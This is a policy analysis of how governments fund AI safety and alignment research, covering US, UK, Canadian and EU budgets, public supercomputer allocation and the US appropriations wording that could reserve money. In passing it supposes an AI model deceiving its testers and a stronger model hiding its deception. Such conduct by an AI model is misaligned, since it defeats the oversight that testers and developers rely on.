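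The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the main US body for testing advanced AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Congress provided up to $10 million for the center for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) put its budget at $11.0 million. That is about what the AI Safety Institute had in 2024.

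The center accounts for about 20% of NIST's $56 million AI budget. CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimates in its *Innovation Lightbulb* that the federal government invested roughly $3.3 billion in AI research outside defense in fiscal 2025. The center's budget is about 0.3% of that. The one-third share that Bengio and colleagues asked public funders to give would be $1.1 billion, or 100 times the center's budget.

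The federal total depends on what counts as AI research. NITRD, the government program that coordinates computing research, separates "core AI" projects, whose main subject is AI, from "crosscut" projects, which belong mainly to another field. A project that uses machine learning to improve weather forecasts could be crosscut. If a law reserved a share of "federal AI research" without saying whether crosscut projects count, the agencies would decide, and they would have a reason to exclude those projects to make the total smaller.

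The administration wants to expand the center in fiscal 2027. Gates and Szakal give the request as $28.0 million, while the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing, gives $27 million. The difference appears to be the inflation adjustment in Gates and Szakal's figure, about $0.9 million for all of NIST's AI work. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists this expansion as the agency's only program increase, with 34 new positions. Almost everything else at NIST would shrink. The center's share of NIST's laboratory funding would therefore rise from 1.3% to 3.8%, or to 3.3% if laboratory funding stayed at the 2026 level.

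Little of this money is for alignment. The center's planned work includes studying Chinese models, promoting the use of American AI abroad, and testing models for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats. The committee's briefing also describes $5 million for publishing evaluations of frontier models and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values." Much of the testing is safety research, but almost none of it could count toward money reserved for alignment.

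In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for the center through 2032, less than the administration requested for 2027. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment. He said it was not yet possible to know how much the center needed. The committee's chairman also supported an increase, according to Roll Call.

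The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the computer science research at American universities, planned to spend $635.65 million on AI in fiscal 2024 and requested $655.23 million for 2026. NSF breaks these totals down by directorate, such as engineering or biology, so they don't show how much is for safety. A project on reliable robots and a project on faster training could both be counted under computer science.

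NSF has run one program specifically for safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. In 2023 it announced $10.9 million in grants under the program, partly with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. That equals 1.7% of NSF's AI budget for 2024, although the grants run for several years. Other NSF programs also fund some safety work, so the true share could be several times higher. It can't be calculated from the published totals, so NSF would have to classify its existing grants before Congress could tell whether a reserved share had added anything.

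NSF's budget could also fall sharply. The administration's 2027 request would cut it from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. If NSF reserved a fixed percentage for safety research, the dollar amount would shrink in proportion.

### Britain's institute and the Alignment Project

Britain gives its AI Security Institute several times as much as the United States gives CAISI. A plan by DSIT (2025), the institute's parent department, budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. The lower amount was meant to maintain its current operations. The plan describes these figures as a guide and allows DSIT to move research money between years and programs, so the £60 million is not reserved.

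In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not state the period this covers. If the institute spends the money evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

The £120 million in new money for the institute is about a fifth of a package that the Reuters report *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Collins, 2026) puts at around £600 million. A biosecurity program gets £165 million, and another £130 million goes to using AI to defend British computer systems. These projects may save lives if someone misuses AI, but they would not help researchers stop a model from deceiving its developers. Counting the whole package as safety research would therefore overstate the funding for that research.

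The institute's share of British spending depends heavily on which budget it is measured against. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute's original £240 million for four years came from £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, which makes its share 12%. The plan also pays for new computers and support for British AI companies. The same £240 million is 0.4% of DSIT's entire research budget for those years, £58.5 billion. The one-third proposal would measure the share against AI research spending alone, which neither budget represents.

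The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a rare public fund specifically for alignment. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) put its total at more than £27 million in February 2026, with 60 projects in eight countries and a second round of grants to come. The institute awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025, and it also offers cloud computing, credits for using commercial models, and advice from its own alignment researchers.

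OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million of the £27 million, or roughly a fifth, and Microsoft also contributed. This money lets the project support more researchers, but it also means OpenAI is helping to fund research on the dangers of products like its own. The institute can protect the research from company influence by choosing the grants itself, though it can't make a company renew its contribution.

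Even with private help, the fund is small compared with what a frontier developer spends. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, so £27 million would cover about eight hours of that spending.

Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that the project started with £5 million in credits from Amazon's cloud business. At $3 per GPU-hour, a round figure for renting an H100, the credits would buy about 2.2 million hours. Divided among 60 projects, that is four chips each for a year, enough to study a small model closely but far too few to train a large one.

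### Canada and the European Union

Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. This was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package in that year's federal budget, most of which was for compute. The institute is also a partner in Britain's Alignment Project, so anyone adding up national budgets has to avoid counting its contribution under both countries.

The European Union has no comparable institute with its own research budget. Its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, announced a tender in 2025 for about €9 million of technical help with safety. The contractors would mostly build tests and assess risks for the regulator. The European Commission says it invests about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programs, so the tender would be about 0.9% of one year's total, or a smaller share each year if the work takes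 more than a year. European research grants also support work on trustworthy AI, a label that covers fairness and privacy as well as alignment.

| Body | Amount | Base | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | $11 million in fiscal 2026 | NIST's AI work, $56 million | 20% |
| US CAISI | $11 million in fiscal 2026 | Federal AI research outside defense, $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025 | 0.3% |
| UK AI Security Institute, before the October increase | £240 million over four years | AI action plan, £2 billion | 12% |
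| UK AI Security Institute, before the October increase | £240 million over four years | DSIT research budget, £58.5 billion | 0.4% |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | 2024 AI package, C$2.4 billion | 2% |
| EU AI Office safety tender | About €9 million in total | EU investment in AI, about €1 billion a year | 0.9% or less |

These shares can't be used to rank countries because their bases differ so much. They also leave out safety grants that general research funders don't label as safety. But the missing grants would have to be very large for safety to make up nearly a third of any of these governments' AI research spending.

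### How the Energy Department shares out its supercomputers

Public supercomputers let researchers use thousands of connected chips at once, which a grant may not. The US Energy Department runs some of the largest and usually gives scientists free time on them if they publish their results.

Frontier, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has about 9,400 nodes, each with four AMD chips for heavy calculation. If maintenance and faults take up 10% of the year, it can provide about 74 million node-hours. In recent years the department has divided time on Frontier and on Aurora, a similar machine at Argonne near Chicago, roughly as follows:

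| Program | Share | Frontier node-hours a year | How projects get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 60% | 44 million | A yearly competition open to all fields |
| ALCC | About 20% | 15 million | A yearly competition that favors the department's missions |
| Director's discretionary time | About 20% | 15 million | The computing center decides |

Scientists apply to INCITE in spring and start work the following January. Experts judge each proposal's scientific merit, and the computing center checks whether the software can make good use of such a large machine. An alignment project competes with simulations of fusion reactors and exploding stars. The model its researchers planned to study may also be obsolete after the wait of more than half a year.

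The director's reserve is quicker. A center can use it for urgent work or for a team that needs a trial run before entering a competition. A director could give alignment research a few million node-hours without any new law, and a successor could just as easily stop.

Projects that win hours share the same chips, and a scheduler sets the order in which their queued jobs run. Frontier's rules give priority to jobs that need much of the machine, since smaller computers can run the rest. They have treated the largest jobs as if they had already waited several days, and have limited jobs on fewer than 92 nodes to two hours. This suits a climate model but not an alignment team that wants to run hundreds of small experiments. A project that exceeds its allocation can often keep running jobs, but they go behind almost everyone else's.

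The department's computing center in Berkeley, NERSC, instead already reserves shares of its time. About 80% goes to the programs of the department's Office of Science, such as fusion and biology, and each program's managers divide its share among the projects they fund. The department could reserve time for alignment by creating another program with its own quota and a manager who understands the subject. The other programs would resist, because their scientists would lose computing time.

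Even a generous share of a public machine would be small by commercial standards. Frontier's chips have a combined peak speed equal to about 15,000 H100s in the arithmetic commonly used for AI, so a fifth of the machine would equal about 3,000. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. All of Frontier would have added less than 1% to that total.

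Larger machines are planned. Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, reports that the administration requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge in fiscal 2027. Reserving 5% would give safety researchers the use of $60 million worth of machines, more than five times CAISI's yearly budget. That quota would be easier to set before the machines open, while no group of scientists depends on the hours.

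### Whether any of the hours are reserved for safety

No major public computing program in the United States or Britain appears to reserve a fixed share of its machine time for safety research, though some have favored such research in less binding ways.

The US National AI Research Resource gives researchers and students computing time, data and models from federal agencies and companies. It began as a pilot in 2024, and its first call for research proposals focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Later calls covered many other fields. Making safety the theme of a call reserves all the computing time in that round for safety research, but doesn't reserve any in later rounds.

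Congress has considered a firmer rule. The CREATE AI Act, a 2023 bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent, would have reserved at least 20% of the resource's yearly compute for projects on topics such as privacy, civil rights, safety and trustworthiness. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Even if it had passed, the whole share could have gone to privacy research.

In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a new bill to put the resource into law. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, told the committee that it would help researchers "develop safe and trustworthy AI," Roll Call reports. Such a general purpose would not require the resource to choose a safety project over a promising capability project.

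The Energy Department's Genesis Mission aims to speed up science by connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI models. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025. The order names fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors as priorities, but it reserves no share of compute for AI safety. It requires security to protect the platform and its data from intruders, which is separate from research on how the models behave.

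Britain has come closest to guaranteeing safety research ongoing access to public computing. In 2023 the government promised the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a network of public supercomputers. Priority puts the institute first when another user wants the same chips, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum number of hours. It helps outside alignment researchers only if they work with the institute.

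The Spending Review also funds a twentyfold expansion of the British resource. Hours equal to 20% of today's capacity would be only 1% of the expanded capacity, but 20% of the expanded capacity would probably be more than the institute could use at first.

### Nvidia's $250 million

The largest recent promise of compute for safety research in Britain came from the chipmaker Nvidia. On October 14, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would provide British experts with computing capacity worth $250 million over the coming years. According to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), a report from the Austrian news agency APA, the AI Security Institute will benefit, and researchers will use the capacity to test AI agents and find ways to reduce their risks.

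EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the commitment covers five years, an average of about $50 million a year. Nvidia will provide computing capacity instead of grants, through British cloud companies that it had not yet named. The work involves research efforts led by Oxford and University College London, as well as Imperial College. They will study the safety of agents, the security of open models, and defenses against threats in real-world settings.

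At October's exchange rate, $50 million a year is over 60% of the institute's planned £60 million. It is more than four times CAISI's whole budget. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would pay for about 1,900 H100s running all year, or roughly an eighth of Frontier.

But the pledge's dollar value doesn't fix the number of hours. If the cloud companies count the capacity at $6 an hour, the same pledge provides half as many. The terms must also settle which chips researchers get, whether unused hours carry over, and whether the capacity arrives evenly or mostly in the fifth year, as OpenAI's pledge allowed. British ministers can ask for these details, but no law lets them demand the hours if Nvidia's plans change.

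The pledge makes the shortage of research staff more pressing, because the universities still have to pay people to use the machines. If each researcher used $250,000 of compute a year, $50 million would cover 200 researchers for a year. Employing them at £100,000 each, including overheads, would cost £20 million a year, a third of the institute's planned budget.

### How hours lose their value

Suppose a public program reserves a million GPU-hours a year for alignment and nobody cuts the figure. An alignment team can receive every hour it was promised and still get much less research out of them than one would expect from the total.

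| What happens | Hours left |
|---|---|
| The program reserves the hours | 1,000,000 |
| A quarter expire while the team is hiring | 750,000 |
| Higher-priority jobs interrupt its work, and it has to repeat a fifth of it | 600,000 |
| The chips run at 40% of the speed of those the capability teams use | 240,000, measured on the faster chips |

The figures are invented, but the last one is realistic. At peak speed, one of Frontier's chips does about 39% as much AI arithmetic as an H100, which is no longer new. Software can widen the gap, because researchers write most AI code for Nvidia chips first, and a team given time on AMD or Intel machines may spend weeks adapting it.

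A long queue delays research more than the interrupted hours in the table do. Suppose each experiment takes six hours and its result determines the next one. A team can run 28 experiments a week with immediate access, but only two if every job waits three days. The accounts will show only that the team used few of its hours, and the program may take some of them back, as public computing centers often do with projects that fall behind.

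Expiry rules stop unused hours from piling up, which could leave a center facing demands for more time than its machines can provide. A program can reduce the harm these rules do to a team by releasing its idle hours to other users and returning them later in the year, or by letting the team exchange them for cloud credits.

None of these remedies helps a team that can't study the strongest models. Developers keep those models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, on their own computers. University researchers mostly work with models whose weights anyone can download, and these models are usually less capable. A method that detects deception in a weaker model might fail on a stronger one that hides it better.

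Credits for commercial models solve part of the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits, and the Alignment Project can offer credits to its grantees. Credits let researchers query a strong model and record its answers, but researchers generally can't examine the model's internal computations or retrain it freely, which many alignment experiments require. The companies also set the price of the credits and decide when to retire a model, even if someone is still studying it.

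A government can negotiate closer access to models with their developers, and the British and American institutes have both tested some models before release under such agreements. A state laboratory that built its own frontier model could grant this access itself. Reserved hours there would be far more useful if they included the right to run experiments on the newest model.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

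The main federal initiatives of late 2026 concern how companies manage risk. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 29, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. None of the reported commitments specifies how much money or compute a safety team must have. A company could comply with a small team and few chips, unless the minimum standards due in January require more.

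The publication Transformer reported on December 4 that three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of these main provisions sets aside research money or compute for alignment.

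Requiring approval for new models could increase safety spending, because a company would have a strong reason to fund whatever research would get its next model approved. But it would favor work that helps with the coming test over research that might take five years, and a university group would gain nothing unless a company hired it. The new regulator would also need a budget, most of which would presumably go to inspections and tests.

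The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would write CAISI into law as part of a broader framework for frontier AI. Roll Call reports that it would also write the research resource into law and override many state AI laws. CAISI and the resource could then outlast a change of administration, but their budgets would still depend on yearly spending laws.

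Congress hasn't finished the appropriations laws for fiscal 2027. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the current stopgap law expires on December 11. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending, so until Congress agrees on a full budget, CAISI is likely to have about $11 million a year instead of the $28 million requested.

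## Writing a reserved share into an appropriations act

For fiscal 2026, Congress specified an amount for CAISI but did not put it in the law itself, so NIST may legally spend the money on other work. Anyone who wants to reserve money for alignment research in a federal program has to decide where to write the figure and what wording should accompany it.

Suppose Congress sets up a federal AI program with $9 billion a year and wants $3 billion of that to go to alignment research. The drafters could use wording from real acts.

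### Authorization and appropriation

Congress normally funds a program in two steps. An authorizing law creates the program, gives it duties and often names a sum that later laws may provide, but it doesn't provide the money itself. An appropriation then lets the agency commit money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Power Over Appropriations*, the Constitution forbids payments from the Treasury without an appropriation, and executive officials can't use their other powers to get around this. A President who wanted to spend $3 billion on alignment would need an appropriation that covered it.

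A House Science Committee bill would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI and require the Commerce Secretary to establish the center within 60 days of enactment, but Congress could still appropriate only $5 million, and the center would have no claim to the rest. Similarly, a law that authorized $3 billion for alignment research would give researchers no money until Congress appropriated funds. Congress can also appropriate more than it authorized, or fund a program that has no authorization. House and Senate rules require the appropriations committees to list unauthorized items in their reports (Congressional Research Service, 2015).

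An appropriation also has a purpose, and agencies may not spend it on anything else. A lump sum has a broad purpose, such as "necessary expenses of the Federal AI Program," while a line item ties an amount to something narrower. With each bill, the appropriations committees publish a report or an explanatory statement describing how they expect the agency to divide its lump sums.

### Four ways to write the $3 billion

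The table assumes that Congress appropriates $9 billion to the invented program and that the program spends all of it.

| Wording | Where it appears | Least it may spend on alignment | Most it may spend on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Committee recommends $3 billion for alignment research" | Committee report | $0 | $9 billion |
| "of which up to $3 billion may be for alignment research" | The act | $0 | $3 billion |
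| "of which not less than $3 billion shall be for alignment research" | The act | $3 billion | $9 billion |
| "of which $3 billion shall be available only for alignment research" | The act | $3 billion | $3 billion |

The phrase "up to" is easy to mistake for a guarantee. If Congress provided "up to $3 billion" for alignment, the director could lawfully spend nothing on it. Including the phrase is worse for alignment than not mentioning alignment at all, because it caps alignment spending that a lump sum would leave uncapped.

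The last two forms differ in whether they also limit how much can be spent. "Not less than" sets only a minimum. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and issues opinions on how agencies may use it, usually reads "available only for" as setting both a minimum and a maximum. When Congress has provided a specific sum for something, an agency generally can't add to it from a more general appropriation. Suppose the program's newest model starts deceiving its testers in March, and the director wants another $500 million for alignment. "Not less than" would allow the increase, while "available only for" probably wouldn't. Critics of fixed shares worry that managers will treat a minimum as a maximum, and under "available only for" the law would require them to.

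Congress uses all of these forms. The fiscal 2026 act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), sets aside "not less than" $16.4 million for enforcing duties on unfairly priced Chinese imports. It also lets NOAA, the ocean and weather agency, use about $400 million only for listed fishery activities.

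A drafter could also write "not less than one third" instead of a dollar amount, so that the minimum rises or falls in proportion if House and Senate negotiators change the program's budget.

None of the four forms reserves any compute. Congress could reserve some by attaching a condition to the money that runs the program's machines. For example, it could bar the program from spending money to run its computing cluster unless alignment teams received a third of the GPU-hours each quarter. If the program broke that condition, all its spending on running the cluster would be unlawful, which is a strong incentive to comply but also a reason for Congress to hesitate.

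### Why a figure in a report does not bind

The rule on committee reports comes from a dispute over a fighter plane. In 1974 Congress gave the Navy money for a new carrier fighter as part of a lump sum. In their report, the House and Senate negotiators told the Navy to adapt the plane that the Air Force was about to choose. The Air Force chose the F-16, but the Navy picked a different design, which became the F/A-18. LTV Aerospace, which had offered a carrier version of the F-16, protested to GAO. GAO found in *LTV Aerospace* (1975) that the Navy had broken no law, because Congress had not put the instruction in the act.

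GAO repeated the rule in a letter about the B-1 bomber, writing that constraints in committee reports "have no legal effect" unless they also appear in statutes.

A case from the following year is closer to the AI example. Congress had appropriated money for the Navy's nuclear-powered frigate program in a single line item, and the committee reports divided it between two ships. GAO decided in *Newport News Shipbuilding and Dry Dock Company* (1976) that the Navy did not have to follow that division because it was not in the act itself. Similarly, a $9 billion line item for "AI safety and capability research" would let the agency decide how to split the money between the two, whatever split the committees put in their report.

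The Supreme Court took the same view in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had used part of its lump sum to run a clinical program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest. Congressional committee reports had discussed the program, but no statute required it. In 1985 the Service ended the treatment to reassign the staff to a nationwide effort, and some of the children sued. The Court ruled unanimously that judges could not review how an agency divides a lump sum, because a lump sum is meant to let the agency adapt as circumstances change. It added that Congress can limit this freedom by statute.

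Under these two precedents, if the AI program's $3 billion appeared only in a report, the director could spend it all on a training run. GAO would find no violation, and an alignment group that lost its funding could not get a court to overrule the director.

There are good reasons not to make committee reports binding. Neither chamber votes on them and the President doesn't sign them, so binding reports would let a few committee members make law on their own. An agency may also learn something during the year that makes the committee's division of the money a bad one. Agencies follow most report language anyway, because the same committees decide their funding the next year. GAO warned in *LTV Aerospace* that an agency that ignored a committee's wishes would risk its relations with Congress.

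That pressure works best on small matters. A director under orders from the President to finish a stronger model by a certain date might well choose to anger the committee rather than miss the deadline. By then, the committee may also have a new chair who cares less about alignment.

### Tables that become law by reference

Congress can give part of a report legal force by referring to it in the act. The 2026 act does this for NIST's main research account. It provides a lump sum of about $1.25 billion and requires that $405.3 million of it go to local projects, in the amounts listed in a table in the explanatory statement. The act also forbids NIST to transfer that money to any other purpose.

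Congress has already reserved almost a third of NIST's main research account by law, for projects that individual members requested. The drafters of the AI program could copy the method: "$3 billion shall be for alignment research, in the amounts specified in the table titled 'Alignment Research' in the explanatory statement." If the table listed separate amounts for interpretability, oversight methods and so on, the agency would have to follow the committee's research plan even after an early experiment showed that one of the methods didn't work. A table with a single line for alignment would protect the total and leave the choice of projects to the scientists.

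When a bill makes part of a committee report binding by reference, only the part it names becomes binding. The House proposals for fiscal 2027 include $256.5 million for economic development grants. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would make the report's table of grant programs binding, including $50 million for a regional innovation program. In the report's text below the table, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) tells the agency to award "not less than 40 percent of grants" from that program to rural communities. This reserved share would not be binding because it isn't in the table.

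It is also unclear whether the percentage applies to the number of grants or to the money. If the agency made 100 awards totaling $50 million and gave 40 of them, worth $100,000 each, to rural communities, it would reach 40% of grants with $4 million, or 8% of the money.

Section 4 of the 2026 act, a general clause about the explanatory statement, leaves that statement as nonbinding guidance. It gives the statement the same effect as one written by a conference committee of both chambers, and in *LTV Aerospace* the Navy was free to ignore an instruction from such a committee. The statement's tables become law only where the act specifically refers to them.

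### A standing percentage or a yearly dollar line

Appropriations acts have covered a single fiscal year since 1789, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts* explains. If Congress reserves $3 billion for alignment in one act, supporters have to persuade it to do so again the next year.

Some minimums are repeated from one year's bill to the next. The 2026 act, the House bill for 2027 and the draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) all reserve at least $16.4 million for enforcing duties on Chinese imports. The account that contains this minimum ranges from $440 million in the House bill to $590 million in the Senate draft, so the minimum is 3.7% of the account in one and 2.8% in the other. Copying last year's line is easiest for a committee, but it keeps the dollar amount the same, so the share shrinks as inflation and growth enlarge the account.

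Alternatively, Congress could put a permanent rule in the law that authorizes the program: "In each fiscal year, not less than one third of the amounts appropriated for the Program shall be for alignment research." The agency would then have to spend at least a third on alignment even if the yearly act contained only a lump sum. The rule would stay in force until Congress voted to remove it, so supporters would not need to win a vote every year.

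A later Congress could still override the rule, because one Congress cannot bind another. A later appropriations act could provide $9 billion "notwithstanding" the one-third rule, or assign $8.5 billion of the $9 billion to capability research, which would leave too little to meet the one-third share. Courts and GAO try to apply both laws before concluding that the later one overrides the earlier, so a $9 billion lump sum without such provisions would leave the one-third rule in place.

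The Tellico Dam in Tennessee shows what it takes to override a standing law. The dam threatened a small fish protected by the Endangered Species Act, but Congress kept funding it, and committee reports urged that work continue. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court held that neither the money nor the reports had created an exception to the Act. The next year, Congress put a provision in an appropriations act that ordered the dam's completion regardless of that law, and the builders finished it. Similarly, a committee that disliked the alignment rule could not cancel it in a report, but Congress could cancel it with one sentence in a long spending act.

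Congress could also put a permanent percentage in an appropriations act. GAO's *The Legal Framework*, a chapter of its manual on appropriations law, treats words about the future as the main sign that such a provision outlasts the fiscal year, so a drafter would write "in this fiscal year and each fiscal year thereafter." But the rules of both chambers discourage permanent legislation in spending bills. A member could object to the provision and have it struck out, so the percentage would be more secure in the authorizing law.

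### How long the money lasts

Each appropriation has a period in which the agency may make obligations, which are legally binding commitments such as signed contracts or awarded grants. After that period ends, the agency can't make new obligations, but it generally has five more years to pay those it has already made.

The 2026 act makes money available for different lengths of time. It sets no period for the Minority Business Development Agency's $50 million, so that money is available for one fiscal year. The $118 million for the Commerce Department's economic statistics offices is available for two years. NIST's research money is available "until expended," which lawyers call no-year money. Congress can also set different periods within one account. The bureau that enforces export controls has $235 million, of which $94 million never expires.

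The choice between one-year and two-year money matters most for a new field with few researchers. Suppose the AI program has $3 billion reserved for alignment but can find only $1.2 billion worth of good projects in its first year. With one-year money, it has to commit the other $1.8 billion to weaker projects by September 30 or lose it. With two-year money, it could use the next year to hire. Multi-year grants ease the problem somewhat, since an agency can usually commit the full cost of a three-year university grant from the first year's appropriation.

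No-year money removes the deadline, but the director could then leave the $1.8 billion uncommitted indefinitely while the capability teams spent their own share, and could truthfully report that the reserved money was still there. OpenAI's pledge had a similar weakness, because it set no milestones within its four years. A good compromise is probably to give alignment two- or three-year money and require a report on how much the program has committed each quarter.

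### When Congress runs late

All of this assumes that Congress passes the yearly act before the fiscal year starts on October 1, which it rarely does. When the bills aren't ready, Congress passes a stopgap called a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running for a few weeks or months.

A stopgap usually continues spending at the previous year's rate and on the previous year's terms, and bars agencies from starting new activities, so its effect on the reserved $3 billion depends on what existed before. The amounts below are for a 72-day stopgap, the length of the current one.

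| Situation before the stopgap | Money for the program | Reserved for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The whole program is new | $0 | $0 |
| The program had $9 billion, and the alignment line is new | About $1.8 billion | $0 |
| The program had $9 billion, and a standing law reserves a third | About $1.8 billion | About $590 million |

If last year's act already had the $3 billion line, the stopgap would normally carry it over, but the program could argue that it had the rest of the year to reach the minimum. It might then spend the autumn on capability research and put off alignment research until the full-year act passed.

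Sometimes Congress never passes a full-year act. In March 2025, it gave up on the 2025 bills and passed a stopgap for the rest of the fiscal year. The stopgap extended the funding structure from the 2024 explanatory statement through September 30, 2025, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2026) notes. The House did not take up the 2026 act until January 8, 2026. Supporters who had planned for an alignment line to start in October 2024 would have waited at least 15 months for any money, unless Congress had written an exception into the stopgap. If the money was available for only one year, the program would then have had less than nine months to commit it.

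### The wording for the US center

NIST's paragraph in the 2026 act includes a binding $5,000 limit on official receptions but does not mention CAISI. CAISI's money is in the explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, a publication that follows appropriations. The statement includes "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work, of which "up to $10,000,000" is to expand that work through CAISI.

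The law therefore doesn't guarantee the center any money, for two reasons. The figure isn't in the act, and even if Congress copied it there, the "up to" wording would still let NIST give the center nothing. The $55 million is worded as a minimum, but it is in the same statement and doesn't bind either. The "up to" ceiling isn't binding for the same reason. NIST puts the center's budget at slightly above $10 million, and if the difference came from this account, NIST broke no law.

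People in Washington often treat such figures as law. A group of House members wrote in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that the 2026 money included $10 million "allocated" to the center. In a budget briefing, the House Science Committee (2026) took the "enacted" amounts for the White House science office from the explanatory statement. This does little harm while an agency follows the statement, but it hides how easily the agency could stop following it.

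The House bill for fiscal 2027 keeps the same structure. It would give NIST's research account a lump sum of $1 billion and reserve $274.6 million of that for local projects through a table in the report. The bill's paragraph for the account does not name the center. The money not bound by a table would fall from about $844 million to $725 million, so the center would compete with the rest of NIST for a smaller sum. NIST could lawfully give the center the $28 million the administration requested, or almost nothing. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own draft on November 12, and the two chambers still have to agree on a text.

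Congress could protect the center's money with one clause, such as "of which not less than $28,000,000 shall be for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation." The 2026 act uses the phrase "of which $175,000,000 shall be for" to reserve money for a program that helps small manufacturers, in the account just below NIST's research account. To protect alignment research, Congress would have to name that too, because otherwise the center could spend the whole sum on testing models for cyber and biological threats.

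Such a clause needs a majority, and a member who proposes one and loses may end up worse off than if they had settled for favorable language in the committee report. In May 2026, Representative Rosa DeLauro proposed a minimum of $30 million for the Justice Department section that prosecutes corrupt officials. The House Appropriations Committee rejected it 29 to 25 (*Full Committee Votes*, 2026).

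## Moving the money afterwards: transfers and reprogramming

After the President signs an appropriations act, an agency can still move some of the money to other uses. A transfer moves money from one appropriation account to another, while reprogramming moves it between purposes within one account. A director who wanted to move $1 billion from alignment research to training a new model would usually find reprogramming much easier.

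### Between accounts and inside one

Under the U.S. Code (2012), an agency may move money between accounts "only when authorized by law." The money normally keeps its original purpose and limits, so an agency can't avoid a restriction by moving the money to a different account. Congress can make exceptions, and it makes a large one for the Defense Department every year.

Reprogramming needs no special authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer and Reprogramming of Appropriations* describes it as generally permitted unless a statute restricts it. The new use must still fit the appropriation's purpose, but GAO requires only a "reasonable, logical relationship" between the two. If the AI program had a single $9 billion account for "AI research," alignment work and a training run would both fit. If Congress put $3 billion in a separate account for alignment research, the director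 would need transfer authority to spend any of it on making models more capable.

The purpose rule restricts what an agency buys, but it protects less once the agency owns the equipment. GAO's *Purpose Availability of Amounts Appropriated for Homeland Defense Radar-Hawaii* (2026) concerns a Hawaii missile-defense radar that the Defense Department developed with research money from fiscal 2018 to 2022. After the funding stopped, the department treated the parts as surplus, and in 2024 it began moving them to a facility to be modified for a radar on Guam. GAO found no violation, because the department had spent the Hawaii money on the Hawaii radar and paid for the modifications with money for Guam. Congress had also told the department to use existing programs to speed up the Guam system.

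An AI program could similarly buy $1 billion of chips for alignment, declare them surplus two years later and give them to the team training its next model. To prevent this, a drafter would have to restrict the use of the chips as well as the money.

### How the Defense Department moves money

A state AI project might belong to the Defense Department, which has unusually broad transfer authority. The *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* lets the Secretary of Defense transfer up to $6 billion between accounts. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* puts the year's total defense appropriations at $839.2 billion. The $6 billion is about 0.7% of that total, but two thirds of the hypothetical AI program's budget. Transferred money takes on the purpose of the account that receives it, so it would no longer be restricted to alignment research. The Defense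 Department also requested another $6 billion of transfer authority with its 2026 request for supplemental funding.

The Secretary may use this authority only for a higher-priority item "based on unforeseen military requirements," and never for an item that Congress has refused to fund. If a rival country released a much stronger model in May, the Secretary could plausibly call a larger training run an unforeseen requirement. But if Congress had already refused to fund that run, the transfer would be unlawful even if the run had become urgent.

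Moving $1 billion would normally take five steps, which the Department of Defense's *Reprogramming of DoD Appropriated Funds* (2015) and the 2026 legislation set out:

1. The department sends Congress a baseline report listing the amount for each program. It has 60 days after the act becomes law to do this, and until then it can't transfer or reprogram most of the money unless the Secretary certifies an emergency.
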